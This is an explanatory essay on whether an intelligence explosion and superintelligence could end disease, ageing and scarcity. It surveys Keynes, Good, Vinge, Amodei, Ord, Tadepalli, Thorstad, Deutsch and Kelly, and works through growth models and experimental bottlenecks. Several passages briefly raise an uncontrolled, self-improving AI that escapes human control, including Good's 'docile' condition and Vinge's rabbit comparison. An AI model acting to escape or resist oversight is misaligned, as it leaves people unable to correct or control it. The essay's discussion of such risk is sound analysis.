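# Could greater intelligence remove disease, accidents and scarcity?

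## What the claim is and where it came from

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines far more capable than people to end most of what shortens or spoils human lives: disease, ageing, accidents, poverty and drudgery. Most versions start with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises faster and faster for a time. The expected result is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds large groups of human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Parts of the idea are older than the electronic computer, since an economist predicted the end of scarcity in 1930. A statistician added thinking machines to the idea in the 1960s, and the head of an AI company gave a timetable in 2024.

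### The argument in steps

Without its details, the vision is a short argument:

1. Much human suffering comes from contingent limits, meaning limits that could have been otherwise, as opposed to those that logic or the laws of physics impose.
2. Contingent limits persist because nobody knows how to remove them.
3. Greater intelligence would supply the missing knowledge.
4. An intelligence explosion would supply the greater intelligence.

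If all four hold, an intelligence explosion would remove much of human suffering, or at least put its removal within reach.

Step 2 is false of some limits, because people can know how to do something and still not do it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that work but whose benefits regulation or misplaced fear has reduced. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he isn't looking for reasons to doubt the vision. The argument therefore applies only to suffering for which ignorance is the real obstacle, and the size of that share has to be worked out case by case.

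The conclusion also does not follow from step 3 alone. Once someone knows how to cure a disease, people still have to test the drug, make it and get it to patients. A defender can add a step to cover this work, or define intelligence to include the ability to act. Amodei does the second. The "powerful AI" he imagines answers questions, but it also orders materials, directs experiments and runs laboratory equipment through a computer.

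### Three grades of limit

Step 1 depends on sorting limits correctly, and they come in three grades.

Some limits exist only because people do not yet have the means to overcome them. Before the vaccine, smallpox killed people because nobody had a way to stop it, but no law of nature made the disease permanent. Even so, Edward Jenner tested vaccination in 1796, and the World Health Organization did not declare smallpox eradicated until 1980.

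Other limits come from physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so a message from Earth to Mars takes about three minutes even when the planets are closest, no matter how intelligent the sender is.

The strictest limits are logical. Not everyone can come first in a race, because coming first means finishing ahead of the others. Neither better engineering nor different laws of nature could change that. Economists call things like first place positional goods.

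It is hard to tell whether the things people most want removed, such as ageing and suffering, are permanent limits or only limits of our present means. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treats ageing as a limit of present means. In his best case, immortality becomes achievable, "or at least a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, also counts suffering as a contingent limit. He expects people to rewrite their own genes with the help of software until unpleasant experience becomes physically impossible, because the molecules that underlie it are gone. Nobody has tested this conjecture, and Pearce concedes that randomised trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades.

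### Four questions inside one word

The question of whether the vision is coherent can mean at least four things. One is whether the description is consistent. A world without smallpox contains no contradiction, but a world in which everyone outranks everyone else does. The other three are whether physics allows the world the vision describes, whether intelligence alone would bring it about without anything else it needs running short, and whether the result would be worth wanting.

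The answers can differ. A world without malaria is logically consistent and breaks no law of physics, but whether more intelligence would be enough to produce it depends on trials, factories, money and governments. Such a world would plainly be good, which is less obvious of a world where nobody needs to work. Showing that no law of nature forbids a cure for ageing does not show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find one soon, because that depends on what the machine could do in the time available with the materials to hand. Writers can easily slip from the first claim to the second.

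### From Keynes to the AI companies

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might by then be solved or close to it. He based this on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a hundred years, and he estimated the gain in technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent a year on top of that. He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, but neither assumption held in the following decades.

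Keynes also limited his forecast by dividing needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Growth could satisfy the absolute needs, but the relative ones might be insatiable, since they rise as people in general become better off. The modern term "post-scarcity" therefore fits his forecast only in a modest sense, in which the goods people need, and most of those they want, take almost no human labour to produce, while things like first place and the best view remain scarce.

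Keynes's best-known figure, the fifteen-hour week, was a guess at how much work people would still want in order to feel content, and it has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since. This counts against any argument that more output leads directly to easier lives. Keynes was also unsure that people would enjoy the leisure if it came. He thought of the adjustment "with dread" because, in his view, evolution had shaped human beings for the struggle they were about to win.

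I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added thinking machines to the claim, which Keynes had made without them. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. At that point, which he guessed would come in 1978, he wrote that there would be "an explosive development in science", far faster than any before it, with medicine making giant strides every month. He assumed that disease would be eliminated and listed this as a cause of trouble, since it would bring overpopulation, just as efficient robots would bring unemployment. The machines would have to suggest political and economic remedies for the problems their existence had created.

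An editor of the volume added a note at the end of the essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor choice, but the general point has held up.

Later writers quote Good's formulation from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes the sentence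 with this condition, but the collection of excerpts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* leaves it out, which makes the claim sound much more optimistic.

Even quoted in full, the remark is only about who would do the inventing, not how long it would take. A machine could take over all invention from human beings and still need two hundred years to cure ageing, if the experiments took that long. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, as he had been about 1978.

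Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave a reason to expect rapid progress. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can simulate those tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations faster still would be an equally large change, and that developments people had placed a million years off might come within a century. This argument is an analogy, and it is weakest where the world can't be simulated well enough to replace real trials. In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think the outcome would be safe, and said Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

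After Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to a wider public. Kurzweil wrote two books about the "Singularity", the popular name for the moment when machine progress outpaces human understanding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), credits a 2001 work by Yudkowsky with the phrase "recursive self-improvement", now the usual name for the feedback loop. Pearce summarises the two men's shared view that AI running on digital computers would go through accelerating cycles of self-improvement and soon make human programmers unnecessary.

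Good's condition that the machine be docile grew into a research programme. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that a controlled explosion would benefit humanity enormously, while an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Several of the best-known proponents of the hopeful argument therefore make it conditional on controlling the explosion.

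The version closest to a forecast comes from Dario Amodei, who works in the AI industry. He describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. His central prediction, which the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes at length, is that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He also expects large gains against mental illness and poverty.

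Amodei's forecast is bold, but much more moderate than Vinge's. He rejects the idea that the world would be transformed in seconds or days, because experiments and hardware take time. He rejects just as firmly the view that extra intelligence would add very little. He admits that his guesses could easily be wrong, and that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI. His essay states the claim carefully, but it is only weak evidence for it because his company sells the technology.

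*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. It takes seriously the possibility that AI progress will keep accelerating, and proposes that the effects might come as a series of transformations rather than a single jump. But it denies that superintelligence would be omnipotent, and says nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. It also requires a superintelligence to outdo large organisations, which already solve problems that no individual could, whereas Good's machine only had to outdo any one person.

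### How much more intelligence buys

Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much a result improves when intelligence increases and everything else stays fixed. In his example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. The planes are a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole result however much the others improve. He names several possible bottlenecks that could limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of living cells.

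Economists have a number for how badly a shortage of one input hurts. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, each input needs the other. Above 1, either can largely do the work of both. A standard formula shows how much hangs on it. Let output $Y$ depend equally on intelligence $I$ and laboratory capacity $L$:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} I^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

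If one unit of each input produces one unit of output, the effect of multiplying intelligence by a hundred without adding laboratories depends on σ. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30 units. If σ is ½, it rises to 1.98 units and stays below 2 however much more intelligence is added. Two people who agree about how intelligent machines will become could therefore disagree this much about the effect on output, only because they assume different values of σ.

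### Two meanings of intelligence

All of this treats intelligence as a quantity, and there are rival accounts of what the quantity is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the fourteen writers of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight:

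$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2019 that a system can succeed at tasks through enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as learning efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge, over a range of tasks.

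Step 3 of the argument does not quite follow from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, even though they define a more intelligent agent as one that achieves more. Their score is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments, and a complicated environment, such as a hospital ward, gets very little weight. A system could therefore score very highly overall and still do poorly there. Even the best possible agent also fails where an environment offers no way to reach a goal.

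Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency leaves step 3 an open question. Even an efficient learner needs evidence, and it can't tell which of two theories of a disease is right if nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. Efficiency also has a limit, because no learner can extract more information from its experience than the experience contains.

The danger is that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument. Someone might support step 4 with evidence that AI systems are getting better at one thing, then in step 3 use "intelligence" to mean the ability to get results in any area. Ord finds this kind of shift in recent mathematical models of the feedback loop. Several of them track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He notes that an intelligence explosion has yet to be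 modelled.

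## How much intelligence an intelligence explosion could supply

The fourth step of the argument relies on a feedback loop to supply the greater intelligence. How much the loop could deliver depends on how strongly each improvement helps with the next, and on how long each one takes. Ord begins with an equation that several recent models share:

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

Here $A$ is the AI's capability, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $r$ measures how strongly that speed depends on current capability. When $r$ is 0, capability rises by a fixed amount each year. When $r$ is 1, it rises by a fixed percentage each year, which is exponential growth. When $r$ is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

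### What decides the exponent

The usual way to work out $r$ starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Progress in his model depends on the number of researchers, $L$, and on how much they have already found:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress, because some of them do the same work and they all have to coordinate. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. As a result, growth is slower than exponential if the workforce stays the same size.

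AI changes this because the technology can enlarge its own workforce. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let $A$ now mean how efficiently they use computing power, or compute. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, so the workforce is $L = CA$, where $C$ is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \quad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

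The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 13 per cent and the explosion fades. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to show whether a real system's exponent is above or below 1 if it is close to 1.

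When $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doubling times that shrink this way have a finite sum, so in theory capability passes every finite level before a certain date. The graph has a vertical asymptote there, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach one. The usual claim is only that the curve might describe much of the growth before something stops it.

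### Each round takes time

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed takes two years to double, and AI systems then do all the work of improving computers. After the first doubling these digital researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This is the case where $r$ is 2 in the equation above.

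Ord objects to reading such a result literally because the feedback comes in separate rounds. A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. This rules out the asymptote even if every round multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last.

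An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The gain per generation then matters much less, and can even shrink, as long as the gains still add up without limit.

The table shows what happens to Solomonoff's example if no round can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Year it finishes, no minimum | Year it finishes, three-month minimum | Speed compared with the start |
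|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 times |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 times |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 16 times |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 | 32 times |
| 6 | 3.94 | 4.25 | 64 times |

At the end of year four there have been five doublings, and computers are 32 times faster instead of infinitely faster. The three-month minimum is only an illustration, but any minimum above zero would keep the speed finite. Growth would still be fast, because four doublings a year multiply speed by 16 every year. By the end of year ten, computers would be about 500 million times faster than at the start if nothing else limited them. In practice, chipmakers have needed more and more people and money to keep improving their chips, and physics limits how far they can go.

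In Ord's examples, real generation times range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, to months for a better way to train a model, to seconds for a change in the software around a finished model. The very short loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too.

He thinks progress could plausibly begin at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve, then speed up as AI takes over the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would settle into a faster exponential, and it would finally level off as capability nears some ceiling. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring ten years of AI progress every year.

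### Research that still needs people

The calculation of $r$ assumed that AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks what happens while some of it still needs people. He treats AI research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and a human workforce $L$ has to do the rest. The elasticity of substitution σ here applies to tasks, and he takes it to be below 1. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity $R$ can't exceed

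$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0, which means no task can make up for another. If AI can do half the tasks, people move to the other half, and each of those gets twice as many workers. Research capacity doubles but can't rise further, however much compute the company buys. A higher σ raises the limit, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. At a σ of 0.5, the limit is $4L$ when AI can do half the tasks and $100L$ when it can do 90 per cent. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limits are about $6L$ and $370L$.

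These limits assume unlimited compute, so actual capacity would be lower. If σ is 0.5, AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and the machines supply as much labour as a hundred human workforces, Tadepalli's formula gives a research capacity of about $55L$. Duplicated effort would reduce the gain in progress further. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research capacity would make progress only ten times faster.

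The limit grows without bound as α approaches 1, so the need for people does not by itself prevent an explosion. Tadepalli shows that AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The computing power it needs to run also has to fall fast enough, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks.

### More workers or better ones

The calculation of $r$ describes an explosion in AI labour, not in intelligence itself. Ord regards such an explosion as a lower limit on what might happen, because the same systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

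Some problems need better researchers, and adding more researchers of the same ability does not help. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It is just as doubtful that enough copies of a mediocre biologist could do the work of a great one.

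Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments. The next is how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips may reach their best possible design far below that limit, and so may neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. The training data might lack what an AI needs for some skills, particularly knowledge that people can't put into words. The starting system could also have flaws that stall the process before it reaches any of these limits.

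Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence, and an AI produced by one is not necessarily close to perfect.

The ceiling on training data matters most for medicine and other practical work. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become very good at the optimisation problems that speed up AI research while improving much less at other valuable work.

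The choice of measure can also make progress look more dramatic than it is. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable at a set of routine tasks, this time would become infinite, but the share of tasks it got right would only rise to 100 per cent. He makes the same point about a popular measure of AI progress, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length could become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

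### Thorstad's case against the explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that rapid growth will then continue until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months. Thorstad argues that such claims need unusually strong evidence. A well-known paper from 1960 fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

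He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it with far more researchers and money.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps run instantly and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm is only ten times faster.
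- Growth runs into physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

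The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the explosion models already include it as β. Thorstad acknowledges that many of them do. The chip industry had to get its extra researchers from outside, while in the AI loop the technology supplies them. An explosion therefore depends on whether the technology supplies researchers faster than the problems get harder.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to measure this in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. They asked how many times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the number is above one, the loop speeds up. Tadepalli lists their estimate as 1 to 4, alongside estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Most of these are above one, though several have ranges that include it.

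Thorstad's bottleneck argument uses the same arithmetic as Tadepalli's limit when σ is 0 and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. Both give a factor of ten. The argument is a good objection to infinite growth and to growth by many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold increase in research capacity would still be enormous.

Ord identifies a different problem with the argument from chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on whether one plots the rating or the odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't show that intelligence grows exponentially, because nobody knows which scale is right.

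In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and a co-author reply to recent sceptics with a new mathematical model and evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible. They conclude that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention, which is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

These replies don't resolve one of Thorstad's objections. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that gains in intelligence bring at least proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent machines, and had cited Alan Turing's early success as evidence. Thorstad answered that one moment in the history of computing can't show what will happen after many rounds of improvement. The estimates that Eth and Davidson use have the same limitation. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Whether growth ends in an asymptote depends on returns along the whole path, and only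 a small part of that path can be measured now.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

AI companies now use their own systems heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It adds that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and will not inevitably become able to. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). He guesses that spending rose steeply from late July because staff got access to a new model. These figures don't measure how much faster the researchers make progress.

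Cunningham and his co-authors ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback from better AI to faster AI research is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, although Cunningham and his co-authors find signs that it is getting stronger.

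The 9 per cent figure is very uncertain. Two of the economists behind it work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In a note for METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli uses different data and finds the loop close to the threshold. In his central estimate, AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This means efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold of one. AI seems to be taking over human tasks fast enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 against the same threshold. When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

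The most uncertain input is the growth of efficiency. One estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is about 3.2-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on using more computing power. The gains that did not were only about 9 per cent a year. Each doubling of research effort brings about 1.4 doublings of efficiency if the first figure is right, but about 0.1 if the second is. In the second case, an explosion without more chips is impossible.

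Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers' labour can replace research compute. Tadepalli summarises the estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. If labour cannot replace compute, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Better data would help, but companies publish little of it. Anthropic has sorted its AI research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only the totals.

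Computing power may keep growing even if the loop stays weak. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient software together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. Even without growth in investment, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. They also warn that ability may not rise as fast as computing power. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, tenfold annual growth would produce one step a year.

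Amodei's hopeful forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years would require research in those fields to go about ten times faster. That would take a great deal of intelligence, though not an unlimited amount, and it would have to include skill at biology as well as at writing software.

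## Whether thinking alone can solve problems

Even if an intelligence explosion supplied that much intelligence, the argument would still depend on step 3, that greater intelligence would produce the knowledge people lack. Many who doubt this step accept that machines may become far cleverer than any human being, but they doubt that people still get cancer because of a shortage of cleverness.

### The case from human history

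In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky argues for that power by looking back five million years, when predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells and venom, and no species ever won the arms race for good. The ancestors of humans had only soft fingers, too weak to break a tree. He says an observer would have laughed at the idea that such animals might one day make steel or alter DNA, since a finger is far too big to take hold of a molecule. Their descendants did both, and also walked on the Moon.

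Yudkowsky points out that humans used one ability, intelligence, to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes, cultivate wheat and tame fire. He attributes people's doubt that a single process could also cure cancer and ageing to a failure of imagination. He also rejects the objection that an AI could do little without a body or money. Early humans started without tools or money and created both, he argues, and an AI with an internet connection would start with much more than they had.

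Yudkowsky's history is good evidence that intelligence has a very wide range of uses, but weaker evidence about how quickly it produces results. Human brains have changed little in the past hundred thousand years, and for nearly all of that time nobody flew or vaccinated anyone. The people who eventually did had inherited metals, glass, printing and the written results of many failed attempts. People got from using their fingers to manipulating DNA through a long series of tools, and they had to build each one before they could use it to make the next. The history doesn't show how many of those steps a cleverer species could have skipped.

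### What Deutsch claims about knowledge

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for his work on quantum computing, makes a more general claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that any physical change someone might want to make in a given time with given resources is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*).

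He supposes that physics allows some change that no amount of knowledge could ever let anyone bring about. That limit, he argues, would itself be a testable regularity in nature, and it would have an explanation. The explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one, so the change would be physically impossible after all.

If Deutsch is right, curing ageing requires only the right knowledge unless a law of physics prevents it, and he thinks none does. In a 2011 radio interview on KERA's "Think", which Jordan (2012) transcribed, he said it would be very surprising if people did not conquer death "in the next few centuries".

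That timescale is much longer than Amodei's, and the principle doesn't shorten it, because a quick cure could be physically impossible even if a slow one is possible. The principle also doesn't explain how anyone would get the right knowledge. No law of nature stops a person from dialling the number that opens a combination lock, but someone who doesn't know the number may have to keep trying for years.

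Deutsch does not think raw intelligence is the answer, and in the KERA interview he said he shies away from the word because it suggests an ability that simply delivers good knowledge. He thinks people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Experience is essential, but mainly for choosing between theories that somebody has already guessed. He likes the physicist John Wheeler's remark that the whole problem is to make mistakes as fast as possible. A machine would therefore learn only as fast as it could discover its own mistakes. It might find a mistake in a proof within a second, but a mistake about a drug's ten-year effects on people would take about ten years to show.

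He also thinks people are already "universal explanation machines" whose understanding is limited only by physics. On this view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but it could not understand anything permanently beyond people, so Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits would not hold.

Nor does Deutsch predict an end to human troubles. He believes that a lack of knowledge causes all evils and that every problem is soluble, but also that problems are inevitable, because knowledge is always incomplete and solutions have side effects. One of his examples is global warming, a slowly worsening problem caused by technologies that improved many other things. When Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, asked him to describe his utopia, Deutsch replied that he opposed utopianism and that the world would never be perfected. Sivers, in *The Beginning of Infinity*,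 records another reason from Deutsch's book, that people's values and aims can keep improving too.

Deutsch's claim that all evils come from a lack of knowledge also depends on a broad meaning of "knowledge". People know how to build nuclear power stations and often choose not to. He could reply that they lack another kind of knowledge, about how to persuade one another or run their institutions, and he does say that ignorance causes war. That reply saves the principle, but it means that much of the missing knowledge is political and moral, and people would have to test it on whole societies.

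### Kelly's objection and what experiments are for

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that one only has to think about problems smartly enough to solve them. *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, discusses a scenario that believers in the Singularity have put forward. A superhuman AI appears on the internet, works out protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later, a courier brings it a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly supposes that such an AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

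He thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can learn how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature, because the answer isn't in it. Someone has to do experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years because cells work at their own pace. Fast simulations don't remove the problem, since researchers have to check a simulated cell against a real one.

One part of the scenario has more or less come true, though not the nanotechnology. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It learned from structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades.

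Old data can support conclusions that nobody has yet drawn, so Kelly goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years.

Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message", which titotal quotes and examines, presents an extreme version of this idea. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a film of a falling apple, though it might still rank the theory below Newton's. This qualification is important because the machine could think of the right theory and still have no reason to prefer it. For an apple that falls one metre, the predictions of the two theories differ by something like a billionth of a metre,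 which no webcam can detect.

Good thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed to solve a problem, but only up to a point. Suppose there are 1,024 equally plausible theories of a disease, exactly one of them is true, and a yes-or-no test takes a month. A researcher who tests the theories one at a time may need 1,023 months, or about 85 years. A better researcher designs each test so that half the remaining theories predict a yes and the other half a no. This researcher needs ten tests, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and finishes in ten months.

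Nine tests can't guarantee the answer, however intelligent the researcher is, because nine yes-or-no results can tell apart only 512 possibilities. To finish sooner, the researcher would have to run tests at the same time or build an instrument that gives more than a yes or a no. In real research, results are also noisy, a test that splits the theories neatly may not exist, and the true theory may not be on anyone's list. Intelligence helps with that last problem too, because someone has to think of a theory before it can be tested.

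### Amodei's five factors

Amodei's position lies between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do or that it needs to be useful. His list overlaps with Genewein and colleagues' list of fundamental limits on superintelligence.

| Factor in Amodei's list | His example | Can intelligence get round it in time? | Closest limit in Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
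| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Partly, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals | The physical world runs in real time, and building things takes time and energy |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results | Partly, by building instruments that collect new data | Incomplete knowledge |
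| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies that attract one another | Hardly at all | Measurements of finite precision |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Partly, for example by improving the trial system | None, as they leave law and regulation aside |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | No | Fundamental physics |

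Amodei expects these factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first. He thinks it "increasingly routes around" them over time, though some will never disappear. This is his main difference from Kelly, who treats the pace of experiments as more or less fixed. Amodei thinks AI would also invent faster kinds of experiment.

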